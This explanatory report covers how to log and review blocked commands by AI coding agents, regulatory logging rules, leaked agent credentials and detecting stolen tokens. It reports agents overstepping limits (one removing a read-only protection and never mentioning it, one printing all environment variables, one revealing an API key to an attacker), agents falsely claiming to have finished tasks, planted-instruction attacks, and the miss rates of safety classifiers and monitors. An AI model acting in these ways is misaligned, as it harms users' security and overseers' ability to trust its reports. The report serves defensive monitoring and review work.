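| Source address | The source and location of the event | The origin of the event |
| Command | The type of event and the things it involved | The type of event and the data or system affected |
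| Decision and outcome | The outcome | Success or failure |
| Matching rule | Only as an optional addition | Not listed |
| Token fingerprint, approver, preceding attempt | Not listed | Not listed |

PCI DSS comes closest to naming refused commands, because it requires logs to capture all invalid logical access attempts. If the web shop's server handles card data and rejects the stranger's request for a list of user accounts, the log should record that rejection. It is less clear whether the requirement covers the command to print the settings file, which was blocked on the laptop and never reached the server. AU-3 requires each recorded event to include an outcome, but the choice of events falls under a companion control, AU-2, which mentions failed accesses as an example.

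PCI DSS requires organisations to keep logs for twelve months, with the latest three months ready for immediate analysis. SP 800-53 lets each organisation set its own retention period.

Surapani and colleagues point out that the audit requirements in PCI DSS assume a single application and a single transaction. A log could meet those requirements by naming Dana as the user, even if nobody could show that she had asked for the command.

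Claude Code and Codex both export technical data using OpenTelemetry, an open standard that has voluntary conventions for generative AI. The 2025 versions of these conventions set common names for details such as the tool, the call identifier and the error type, and made recording the tool's arguments optional. They had no common field for permission decisions, so products use their own. Claude Code exports "reject" where Codex exports "denied", and a company that uses both has to translate between them before it can count its refusals.

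In 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on agent identity, an early, non-binding discussion document. According to Surapani and colleagues, the paper notes that companies' existing audit systems weren't designed for agents that delegate work to one another, and it calls for logs that agents can't tamper with. That recommendation is more about protecting the log than about which fields it should contain.

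Other international guidance from 2026, also voluntary, recommends that developers record an agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. A rejected plan differs from a blocked attempt because the agent never issues a command for an enforcement point to refuse. If the web shop's agent considered printing the settings file and decided against it, the only trace would be in the text the model wrote while working, which some companies, such as Elastic, don't log. Refused commands seem more important for finding misuse of a token, because they show what somebody tried to do with it.

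### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its logging rules apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of their use. Annex III lists these uses, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Others are part of products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery.

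The web shop's coding agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that ranked job applicants for the company probably would be. Surapani and colleagues note that a system in one of the listed fields can still be exempt if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task and doesn't materially influence a decision. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, or to monitoring the system after its sale and during its use. For most systems, the article doesn't list the fields a log must contain. The aai-institute's *Record-keeping* also concludes that the EU AI Act gives no specific guidance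 on what data to record.

Systems for remote biometric identification, such as software that recognises faces in a crowd, are the exception. Their logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The last item resembles the web shop's `approver` field. Even this more detailed list does not require the input for unsuccessful searches.

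Article 19 applies to providers, the organisations that develop a system or put it on the market under their own name, and Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use it. Each must keep the automatically generated logs under its control, according to datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*. If a supplier stores the logs for a customer, the two need to establish who controls them.

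Both articles require logs to be kept for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a period suited to the system's purpose, which may be longer, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, sets a different one. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for those uses and on 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

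Articles 12, 19 and 26 don't mention refused commands. Article 12 could cover some of them, because it includes events that help identify situations in which a system "may" present a risk. If an agent that ranks applicants repeatedly tried to open their medical files, the attempts would surely be relevant, even if a rule blocked every one. The text doesn't settle whether blocked attempts count, however. A provider could argue that they show the safeguards working and therefore no risk, though that seems weak, since the agent might next try a file the rule doesn't cover.

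The retention periods are much clearer, and some products' defaults fall short of them. By default, Claude Code keeps session transcripts and SecureAuth's gateway keeps entries for less than six months, so a company relying on either for a high-risk system would have to copy the records elsewhere. If PCI DSS also applied, the company would need to keep the relevant entries for a year.

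## What do blocked attempts tell a reviewer?

A blocked attempt shows that an enforcement point refused a command, but not why the command was issued. The web shop's log contains one refusal, for `cat /srv/shop/.env`, which could have had at least five causes. To tell them apart, a reviewer usually has to read the surrounding entries.

### One refusal with five possible causes

The table gives an invented history for each cause. In the last row, the server has its own rule protecting the settings file.

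| Cause | Before the refusal | After the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is too strict | Dana asked the agent to find a wrong setting, and the rule has stopped other developers' agents from doing the same | Dana approves the command or opens the file herself |
| The agent made an ordinary mistake | Dana asked for a copy of the template, `.env.example` | The agent opens the template and carries on |
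| The agent followed a planted instruction | The agent read a bug report from outside the company, and its task had nothing to do with settings | The agent tries to contact an address the company has never used |
| The agent pursued its task past a restriction | A deployment failed because the agent lacked a password | The agent searches other files for one |
| A stranger used the agent's token | The laptop's log has no matching command | The server refuses more requests, for things the agent never asks for |

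Strict rules can block a lot of legitimate work. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 programming tasks under three levels of restriction. At the strictest level, agents could reach only approved internet addresses, write to a few folders and use no administrator rights. Nobody told the agents about these limits, and the tests involved no attacker. Of 2,051 runs, 675 (about a third) contained at least one refusal. The share was 14.4% for tasks whose standard solution still worked under the restrictions and 67.8% for tasks that the restrictions made impossible.

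An ordinary mistake often involves the wrong target. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computer cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. If an agent then asks which job the user meant, a reviewer can be fairly confident that it had only guessed.

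Many agents don't correct themselves so neatly. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested software that checks agents' tool calls against formal rules. One small model made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions because it kept repeating calls that the software had already refused. When the refusal explained what was missing, the same model made 144 blocked calls for 104 actions. Across the five models tested, explanations raised the share of refused actions that agents later completed properly from 5.5% to 9.1%. Even with explanations, agents never properly completed more than 90% of refused actions, so the lack of a correction is weak evidence of anything worse than a mistake.

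When an agent follows a planted instruction, as in the earlier example of hidden text in a bug report, the identity fields look normal. Surapani and colleagues compare this to the "confused deputy" problem in computer security, in which a program uses its legitimate powers for someone who lacks them. Better clues are a command that doesn't fit the task and outside text that the agent read shortly before issuing it.

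Anthropic also lists a model pursuing its own goal as a possible reason for dangerous actions, though the company wrote that it didn't currently see this in practice. In a log, such a model might look much like an agent that was too eager to finish its task, since the entries record actions and not motives.

### When an agent finds another way

An agent that carries on after a refusal is often doing what its developers intended. Anthropic says that when Claude Code's classifier blocks a command, the software instructs the model to find a safer path and not to work around the block. Similarly, in OpenAI's Codex, a second agent reviews commands that would leave the sandbox and gives reasons when it refuses. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex, when used inside OpenAI, found an acceptable solution after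 more than half of these refusals.

To see what agents do when a command is blocked, Davidovich and colleagues ran one agent 100 times on each of two tasks under the strictest restrictions and read all 200 records. The typical run cost about three times as much as an unrestricted one. Almost all the extra cost came from the agent abandoning the blocked route and building another, for example by compiling tools from source code.

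A search for refusals followed by success would therefore return a lot of ordinary work. A reviewer can narrow it by asking whether the agent's new route reached what the rule was protecting. For example, a rule that blocks an unfamiliar download site has worked if the agent then gets the same package from an approved site, but a lock on a file has failed if the agent removes it.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its examples of agents that tried to edit a read-only file. One agent looked up the file's permissions, reported that the file was locked and changed nothing, which the audit classes as diagnosis. Another agent, whose instructions included a policy on protected files, removed the protection during a large rewrite, made its edits and never mentioned removing it. A third agent tried several ways around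 the lock and reported the problem only when it met a prompt for an administrator's password.

In a log that kept only refusals, the first two agents could look the same, because each began with a refused edit and may have had no other refusal. They differ in the successful commands that followed. The closing message also matters, because the one from the agent that removed the protection gave the developer no reason to check.

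A person can also supply the way around a block. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, the security company NordLayer found an employee who had asked an AI assistant for pages from the company's internal documentation. The assistant's official connection appeared to block access. The employee then asked whether a personal API token would work instead, and it did.

A reviewer who reads the refusal and the success together can see that the token gave the assistant access that the official connection had withheld. The documentation service's log would also show a token with no history. A stranger using a stolen token might leave a similar record.

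It is still unclear whether the company meant to keep those pages away from AI assistants or only set up the connection badly. The employee may just have wanted a convenient way to read them. The company should revoke the token in either case, but if the connection is badly configured, it also needs to be fixed, or the next employee will do the same thing. NordLayer sells monitoring software, so it has a commercial interest in such stories. One incident also doesn't show how common such incidents are.

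### A procedure for reviewing refusals

A reviewer can begin by grouping refusals by session and by token, because a raw count mostly measures how often agents retry. In the tests by Davidovich and colleagues, runs that hit the network restrictions averaged 10.5 network refusals each, while runs that hit the limits on administrator rights averaged 1.4 refusals for that reason. Five tasks accounted for half of all the refusals. One of the five was impossible under the network restrictions, so the agents working on it were retrying something that could not succeed.

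Grouping blocked attempts by session shows what one agent was trying to do. A reviewer who groups by token also sees requests in the server's log that belong to no session, which is where someone using a leaked token would appear. SecureAuth's gateway can also filter by person or by a single connected copy of an agent, according to *Investigate agent activity*. The documentation warns that the "actor" on a tool call is always the agent and the person's name is in a separate field, so a report based only on the actor field would attribute every Claude Code call to Claude Code rather than to the person using it.

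A reviewer then needs to rank the groups by what the commands would have done if they had run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a scale that could be used for this, although Anthropic used it to grade whole sessions. A score of 0 means a reversible action confined to the local workspace, 7 means damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database, and 10 means irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all its source code. A second scale measures how explicitly the user asked for the action. On these scales, one unrequested attempt to delete the web shop's orders would rank far above fifty refused downloads.

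For each high-ranking group, the reviewer reads the whole sequence, from the user's request to the agent's closing message, including the commands that succeeded. The reason for a refusal can also help. In SecureAuth's log, for example, the message "no policy permits this tool" often means only that an administrator hadn't thought about the tool yet.

A log may contain no long runs of refusals because the agent software cuts them short. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after its classifier has refused three commands in a row or twenty in a session. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews, according to OpenAI's documentation. A session that ends at one of these limits is worth reviewing early, because the agent might have continued without the limit.

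What to correct depends on the cause:

- If the rule is too strict, an administrator can add a narrow exception and check that it covers the refused command and little else.
- If the agent made a mistake, a clearer instruction may be enough.
- If the agent followed a planted instruction or pushed past a restriction, the company can take away permissions the task doesn't need, so that a similar command would fail even without the rule. It should also find and remove any planted text.
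- If a stranger may have the token, the company should revoke it first and investigate afterwards. (The signs that point to a stranger are the subject of a later section.)

A blocked attempt that turns out to be harmless is still worth reviewing, because the rule that blocked it can cause harm. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) argues that users who meet repeated false refusals may switch off the check or grant the agent much wider permissions. Anthropic's usage data are consistent with this. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rule allowing shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. These users were reacting to frequent requests for permission as well as to refusals, so the data don't isolate the effect of a bad rule.

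### Why most alarms are false when misuse is rare

A large company will have too many refusals to read and will want software to pick out the suspicious ones. How well the software works depends heavily on how rare misuse is.

Suppose a company has 10,000 blocked attempts, of which 20 are misuse, and a test that flags 90% of the misuse and 2% of everything else. The test will flag 18 cases of misuse and about 200 other attempts. Although it is fairly accurate, only about 8% of its alarms will be real, so a reviewer who opens one will usually find nothing wrong.

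Now suppose the company adds a second signal, which appears in 80% of misuse and 1% of everything else. If the two signals are independent, about 14 of the 18 real alarms will have the second signal, and so will 2 of the 200 false alarms. About 14 of the 16 alarms with both signals are therefore real.

| Attempts the reviewer opens | Misuse | Other | Share that is misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All blocked attempts | 20 | 9,980 | 0.2% |
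| Those flagged by the first test | 18 | About 200 | About 8% |
| Those with both signals, if independent | About 14 | About 2 | About 88% |
| Those with both signals, in the worst case | 14 to 16 | About 100 | 12% to 14% |

Independence here means that harmless attempts flagged by the first test are no more likely than other harmless attempts to show the second signal, and that the same holds among cases of misuse. Independence often fails because one harmless event can set off both signals. If the first test flags unfamiliar internet addresses and the second flags unusual working hours, a developer on a business trip will trigger both.

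The last row of the table shows the worst case. The second signal appears in 1% of the 9,980 harmless attempts, or about 100. If all 100 are false alarms from the first test, the second signal removes only half of that test's false alarms. The number of real cases with both signals hardly changes, because signals that cover 90% and 80% of the misuse must overlap in at least 70% of it, or 14 cases. The benefit of the second signal therefore depends almost entirely on how many of the first test's false alarms also show it.

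A company can measure the overlap by taking past alarms that reviewers found to be harmless and calculating what share also had the second signal. If the share is close to 1%, the signals are working as hoped. If it is close to 50%, the company needs a different second signal, such as a missing entry in the agent's own log.

Even with independent signals, the company now misses about 6 of the 20 cases, compared with 2 when it used the first test alone. Attempts with only one signal still deserve attention, perhaps through a weekly random sample, and the rest can't be assumed safe.

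### How often deployed agents meet a refusal

Some refusal rates are public, but they measure different things. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission requests. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one refusal by Claude Code's classifier. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI, in which Codex took 10,000 actions and the reviewing agent examined the 720 that would have left the sandbox, refusing 7 of them.

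| Who refuses | Share refused | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's users | 3% | Requests for permission |
| Claude Code's classifier at Gusto | About 10% | Sessions, with at least one refusal each |
| OpenAI's reviewing agent | About 1% | Actions that would leave the sandbox |
| OpenAI's reviewing agent | 0.07% | All actions |

A company can compare its refusal rate with these figures only if it counts refusals the same way. None of the figures combines refusals by rules, people, classifiers and online services. There also seems to be no public figure from a large deployment for the share of refusals that turned out to be misuse, which is the number a reviewer would most want.

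When Anthropic ran its classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

Even at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, most of the classifier's refusals would be mistaken if dangerous commands are rare. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 calls, 10 of them dangerous, the classifier would block about 8 dangerous calls and about 40 harmless ones, so only about one refusal in six would be justified.

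OpenAI's reviewing agent approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had already approved. The remaining 0.9% is a rough estimate of how often the agent wrongly refused such requests, but some of those requests may have been dangerous commands that a user let through.

In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it, while a classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after they had answered fifty or more requests. Testers might be more careful with their own code than in a test environment, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Still, the result weakens the case for treating a name in the `approver` field as proof that somebody understood the command. A reviewer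 should give less weight to an approval that came at the end of a long series.

The classifier did much worse in an independent test of 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted target or the acceptable level of risk was not. According to a summary, BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, Claude Code blocked 27 of the 142 actions that went too far (19%) and 22 of the 111 that were acceptable (20%). In this test, then, a block was almost no evidence that the action was wrong.

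The tasks were designed to be difficult, and Claude Code allows ordinary edits inside a project without sending them to the classifier. But even among the actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the others. The classifier seems useful against clearly dangerous commands, but when a request is vague, a reviewer can't assume that it blocked the right actions.

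### Letting software review the log

Some companies now use a model for the first stage of review. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's own procedure. When security software on a laptop raises an alert about Codex, an AI agent reads Codex's log, including the user's request, the approvals, the results and any blocked network connections. It passes its analysis to the security team, who decide whether the activity was expected, a harmless mistake or a case for escalation. The company also uses the log to see how often the sandbox blocks or flags a connection, and where its settings need adjusting. OpenAI gives no error rates for the AI agent.

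OpenAI has also used a model to check its internal coding sessions for misbehaviour afterwards. In five months the model reviewed tens of millions of agent runs, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. It raised moderate alerts for about 1,000 conversations, many of them deliberate tests by OpenAI's staff, and no alerts of the highest severity. It also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. That is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice, so the comparison leaves out problems that both they and the model missed.

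Experiments with planted attacks can measure misses directly, because the researchers know where the attacks are. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and ran Claude Code's classifier on them. Anthropic says the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after it was given more information about the project, such as whether a code repository was public. Part of the final test used attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Trębacz and colleagues tested OpenAI's reviewing agent on synthetic cases. The reviewing agent refused 90.3% of the cases in which an agent overstepped and 90.2% of all planted instructions. It refused 99.3% of the planted instructions to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data.

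Another approach is to learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it, much as Denning proposed in 1987. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes software that divides an agent's run into stable groups of steps and checks whether each group meets certain conditions. It outperformed several general-purpose models on the same task. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reports an F1 score above 0.94 (an average of the share of attacks found and the share of alarms that were real), but its method needs labelled examples for each kind of work.

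A score like this can also mislead because it depends on how common attacks are in the test. If half the runs in a test were attacks and the software scored 94% on both measures, it would be flagging about 6% of normal runs. The same software would raise about 600 false alarms and 19 real ones on the invented company's 10,000 blocked attempts.

Other detectors have done much worse on normal activity. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* mentions a detector, trained on about 35,000 synthetic records, that wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless data. At the invented company, it would flag about 6,700 harmless attempts, and a reviewer would do almost as well by opening entries at random.

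A simple classifier can be a better reviewer than a large language model. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested both on finding runs in which an agent claims to have finished a task that it hasn't, as an agent might after a command is refused. Such false claims accounted for 45% to 48% of failures in some settings. The test compared five language models with simple classifiers that look for words associated with false claims. Each method's score was the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen false claim above a randomly chosen true one, so guessing would score 0.5. On one set of tasks, no language model scored above 0.65, while a simple classifier reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. On another set, the simple classifier reached 0.95.

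For the same amount of human reading, the simple classifiers found four to eight times as many false claims as the best language model. They would need training on each company's own records, and nobody in that experiment tested them on refused commands. Still, a company with a few hundred reviewed refusals could try a simple classifier before paying for a language model to read every session. A simple classifier also can't follow instructions, whereas text that an attacker has written into a log may mislead a language model reading it.

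## How do agents' credentials leak, and how soon are they used?

In the web shop example, the stranger found the token in a configuration file that a developer had published. Coding agents make such accidents more likely because they need working passwords and tokens, and their software saves many of the commands they run. A token can also leak in a transcript sent to another company, or a thief can steal it from a developer's computer or a supplier that stores it.

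### A saved permission with the token inside

Claude Code asks for permission before it runs most shell commands. If Dana answers "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves a rule in `.claude/settings.local.json`, a file in the project's folder, and stops asking about that command. Suppose she approves a restart command that has the web shop's token typed into it. The file might then look like this:

```json
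{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Bash(npm test:*)",
      "Bash(curl -X POST -H \"Authorization: Bearer EXAMPLE-TOKEN\" https://shop.example/restart)"
    ]
  }
}
```

The rule for `npm test` is a pattern and contains nothing secret, but the rule for the restart is the exact command, including the token. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* gives a similar example.

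To keep the file private, Claude Code configures Git, the program that tracks changes to the code, to ignore it. But it stores this instruction in the developer's personal settings, not in the project, so the instruction has no effect on a colleague's laptop, in a folder that becomes a Git project later, or on a file that somebody has already committed (saved to the project's history).

Apiiro, an application security company, searched public GitHub for the file in early November 2026 and found 104,185 copies in 103,617 repositories, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. Of these copies, 1,122 (about 1.1%) contained secrets, with 1,379 different secrets in total. When Apiiro included older versions of the file, settings files that teams share on purpose, and saved transcripts of agent sessions, the total rose to 2,539 secrets in 1,994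 repositories.

More than a third of the 1,379 secrets gave direct access to a database. Others included 43 logins for public servers and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. Most of the files belonged to individual developers, but 63 organisations were also affected. One had exposed the owner's password for a medical-records database.

Apiiro didn't test whether any of the secrets worked. It counted a secret as real if an AI reviewer accepted it and it either matched a known provider's format or was a password next to a public server address (Reed, 2026, *SecBlog Weekly 011*). Some of the 2,539 exposed secrets may therefore have expired or been false positives, though one organisation confirmed that its key was live.

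In an earlier study of 18,470 public Claude settings files, the security company UpGuard described such files as containing no credentials. At the rate Apiiro found, about 200 of them would have contained one.

### Why scanners miss these secrets

Many companies rely on secret scanners, programs that search code for passwords and tokens. Apiiro ran two popular ones on the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog flagged 643, but they both flagged only about 300 of the same files, and both missed 215. A company that ran both scanners would therefore catch far more than with either alone but still miss about one file in five.

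Scanners mostly look for recognisable formats, such as the fixed prefix a provider puts at the start of its keys. They can miss a database password in the middle of a command, which can be an ordinary word, as Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports from Apiiro's study. GitHub's own check can block code containing a secret before it becomes public, but by default it misses database login strings and private keys, according to Cybernews' *Public GitHub code reveals a major issue*.

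A company can avoid the problem of formats by blocking the settings file by name. GitLab can reject any upload that adds the file, whatever its contents, but this rule doesn't check changes to a copy that the project already tracks. Rejected uploads are also worth reviewing, because each one is a blocked attempt to publish a settings file from a laptop.

### Anthropic's response

Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied to the findings on the forum Hacker News. He wrote that "historically Claude Code has not done secret scrubbing" and that the company was looking into ways to prevent the leaks, including basic secret scanning. He also recommended automatic mode, in which a classifier makes most permission decisions. When a reader pointed out that the same exposure could happen in that mode, he agreed.

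Cherny argued that people must have created the exposed copies by hand and committed them, because Claude Code tells Git to ignore the file when creating it. The evidence against this is fairly strong. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that GitGuardian, which sells secret scanning, reviewed about 3,000 appearances of secrets in these files and found every one in a rule with exactly the form that Claude Code's permission prompt writes. A person could still have committed a file that Claude Code wrote. But Apiiro found that in 539 of the 1,105 repositories with a secret in the current file, a commit that changed the file named Claude as co-author.

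If the agent made the commit, the agent-side log should contain the command and its time. A reviewer could then see when the exposure may have begun, which is the first thing to establish after a leak.

GitGuardian also did its own count of the credentials that developers uploaded in this file between January 2025 and 7 November 2026, including those in copies they later deleted. It found 31,088 different credentials, of which 5,343 (17%) worked when GitGuardian detected them. The monthly number peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell to 959 in October, and GitGuardian doesn't know why it fell.

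### Other files, and packages built from them

The same settings file can also leak through sites other than GitHub. The AI security company Lakera monitored about 46,500 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and found 428 copies of the file, 33 of which (about one in thirteen) contained credentials. GitGuardian found one Cloudflare token in 559 versions of a single software image on Docker Hub, a site for sharing ready-to-run programs. Deleting the file from the project would leave the token in all 559 versions.

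Agents need credentials to reach MCP servers, and developers often paste these into configuration files. *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Hush Security examined about 82,000 such files on public GitHub and found what looked like an actual secret in 12% of the places for a credential. Hush didn't test whether these secrets worked. It also found 243 files whose current version contained no secret but whose history still did.

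Developers also put working keys in the instructions they write for agents. Radware's *The New .env* found credentials in agents' instruction files, and in two-thirds of the repositories where it found one, the key appeared in none of the project's other documentation. According to Radware, this is because an agent reads the file literally, so a placeholder wouldn't work.

Agents' contribution to the overall problem is harder to determine. GitGuardian counted about 29 million new secrets on public GitHub in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. About 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code leaked secrets, twice the average rate, according to TechRadar's *Over 29 million secrets were leaked on GitHub in 2025*. But Claude Code users may be less experienced than other developers or work on projects that need more keys, so the comparison doesn't show that the agent caused the difference.

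### Ten sessions that sent passwords to a third party

A secret can also leak without being published. When an agent reads a file, its software normally sends the contents to the company that runs the model.

TechRadar describes a leak of this kind that NordLayer found. A quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions told the assistant to get a GitLab token from a configuration file, which also held production passwords and credentials for the company's personnel and business intelligence systems. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to an external AI service.

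The assistant then encountered a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file. It printed all the computer's environment variables (named values that programs can read), which exposed more passwords. It then wrote for the first time that it had "leaked secrets into this session's tool output" and recommended replacing them.

This case shows a limit of one of Apiiro's recommendations, which is to keep secrets in environment variables and refer to them by name in commands. That would keep the web shop's token out of the settings file, but an agent that prints every variable would still send the token to the model's provider.

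NordLayer's account doesn't mention any misuse. A copy at an AI provider is much less exposed than one on public GitHub, but it is still outside the company's control. The leak could happen without any of the ten reads being blocked, so a review of blocked attempts could have missed it completely. A log of file reads like Elastic's would have shown the assistant opening the same sensitive file repeatedly, and a reviewer could have noticed well before the assistant did.

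### Theft from computers and suppliers

Thieves also collect credentials directly from infected machines. GitGuardian analysed 6,943 machines infected in Shai-Hulud 2, an attack that spread through software packages, and found 33,185 different secrets on them. Of these machines, 59% were build servers, which test and package code automatically. A company that logs agents only on developers' laptops would have no agent logs from its build servers.

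Microsoft (2026) found that untrusted text on GitHub could lead a Claude Code agent running on a build server to expose the server's credentials. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

A supplier that connects a customer's systems often stores the customer's tokens, so a thief who breaks into the supplier can take tokens from many customers at once, as happened with the chat service Salesloft Drift in 2025. The customer may have made no mistake and would find no sign of the theft on its own laptops or in its repositories. Its first evidence might be an unfamiliar request in the log of the service that accepts the token.

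### How soon somebody finds and uses a leaked token

*AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, an article by GitGuardian in Help Net Security, describes a test of how well an agent could find leaked secrets. GitGuardian used an attack framework that gives a language model ordinary tools but no secret scanner. The researchers planted nine credentials in a simulated repository, some in configuration files and others in old versions or side branches. Some prompts asked the agent to look for secrets, while others asked only for an assessment of the repository's security.

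The agent found eight of the nine credentials in every run in which it investigated. One was a key that the simulated developer had committed and then deleted in the next commit. The model declined to use any of the credentials, so the test measures discovery but not how soon an attacker would try them. The article doesn't report the number of runs or how many ended without an investigation.

Other figures come from real attacks, including some in Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*. They measure different stretches of time:

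| Case | Start | End | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitGuardian's test | The agent begins its task | It begins looking for secrets | 6 to 13 seconds |
| Intrusion disclosed by Microsoft | An agent begins searching GitHub | It begins taking data from a company's store of secrets | 5 minutes |
| Some intrusions in an FBI alert | Attackers pick a target | They have privileged access | Under 3 hours |
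| Campaign observed by Google | An attacker begins planning | The campaign has stolen thousands of credentials | Under 6 hours |
| Key stolen from METR | First use of the key | Last use | About 3 weeks |

An agent finds a secret quickly once it looks in the right place, and the first attempt to use it can follow almost at once. In Microsoft's case, finding the secret, signing in with it and reaching the data all happened within five minutes. The damage can continue for much longer. At METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, an attacker got an agent to reveal the key for its model provider and used up an estimated $600,000 of credits.

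None of these measurements starts when the owner published the secret, so they don't show how long a newly leaked token usually goes unused. Some leaked tokens stay usable for years. Truffle Security, which makes TruffleHog, found 543,699 working credentials in a large collection of public code, with a median exposure of more than two years. GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that over 64% still worked in January 2026.

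These long exposures don't mean that attackers ignored the keys. A stranger may have had a working key all along, and owners may have revoked many of the keys that attackers misused openly, which would remove them from Truffle Security's count. Both companies sell secret scanning, so they benefit from alarming numbers. Still, testing whether a credential works is better evidence than judging it by its appearance, as Apiiro does.

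### What the timing means for reviewing a log

If the web shop reviews its logs once a week, a token stolen just after one review could be in use for seven days before anybody looks. A weekly review has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of falling within a particular five-minute intrusion. The review could still show which commands the stranger sent and what data they reached, but it couldn't prevent the theft.

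A weekly review is more useful against slow misuse. If METR's attacker spent the credits at a steady rate, a reviewer who noticed the unfamiliar use within a week would have limited the loss to about $200,000.

To stop a five-minute intrusion, software has to read the server's log continuously and revoke the token without waiting for a person. But a false alarm would then stop the agent's legitimate work, and most alarms are false when misuse is rare. The web shop could revoke the token automatically when a scanner finds it in public code, which is strong evidence of a leak, and just alert Dana when the server receives an unusual request. Tokens that expire after an hour would make old leaks harmless, but an attacker who needs only five minutes could still finish before a newly leaked token expires.

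How long leaked tokens stay public affects how long a company should keep its logs. A reviewer who finds a leaked token needs the server's log going back to the day the token became public, since someone could have misused it at any time after that. If the token was public for two years and the company kept its logs for the twelve months that PCI DSS requires, the reviewer could check only the second year.

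## How can logs show that someone else is using a leaked token?

A stranger who sends a command with the web shop's token doesn't have to log in, so the server has no failed login to record. Stricter login checks don't help, because the token's real owner has already passed them. According to Microsoft's *Token theft playbook*, a stolen token can work even if the owner used a second factor to get it, such as a code from a phone.

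The server can still record each request's source, arrival time and requested action, and whether the token permits that action. A reviewer has to find every request made with the token, and can then use these details to tell the agent's requests from someone else's.

### Searching by token fingerprint

A log can store a fingerprint of each token instead of the token itself, and a reviewer can use the fingerprint to find where a leaked token was used. In GitHub's audit log for companies, the fingerprint is a SHA-256 hash, a fixed-length value computed from the token. GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise* explains that someone who finds a leaked token can compute its hash and search for every entry with the same value. The entries also include the token's type and, where applicable, its permissions. GitHub began adding the hashes to its records of Git activity in 2023,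 according to *Authentication Metadata for Git Events* (2023).

GitHub's command for macOS and Linux writes a token's hash in base64, the notation used in GitHub's sample search, but its script for Windows PowerShell writes it in hexadecimal. A search in the wrong notation would probably return nothing, and the reviewer might conclude that nobody had used the token. Searching first for a token that is known to be in use would catch this mistake.

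In Amazon's cloud service, AWS, each access key has an identifier and a secret part, and the audit log, CloudTrail, records only the identifier. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* notes that temporary credentials have their own identifier. A search for a permanent key's identifier would therefore miss commands that someone sent with temporary credentials obtained from that key.

Microsoft's identity service, Entra, puts two identifiers in its access tokens. One is unique to the token, and the other is shared by all tokens from the same sign-in. Microsoft recommends using the shared identifier to follow a session across email, files and chat. Before these identifiers were available, investigators had to combine several tables, "often with limited accuracy", according to Microsoft.

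| Service | What a reviewer searches for | What the search can miss |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | The token's SHA-256 hash | Actions on GitHub's website, which involve no token |
| AWS | The access key's identifier | Temporary credentials with other identifiers, and entries where the field is empty |
| Microsoft Entra | The identifier of the token or of the session | Some combined entries, and entries from background processes |

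For the web shop, a search for `7d3e91` returns the agent's requests and the stranger's together.

### Comparing requests with the token's past

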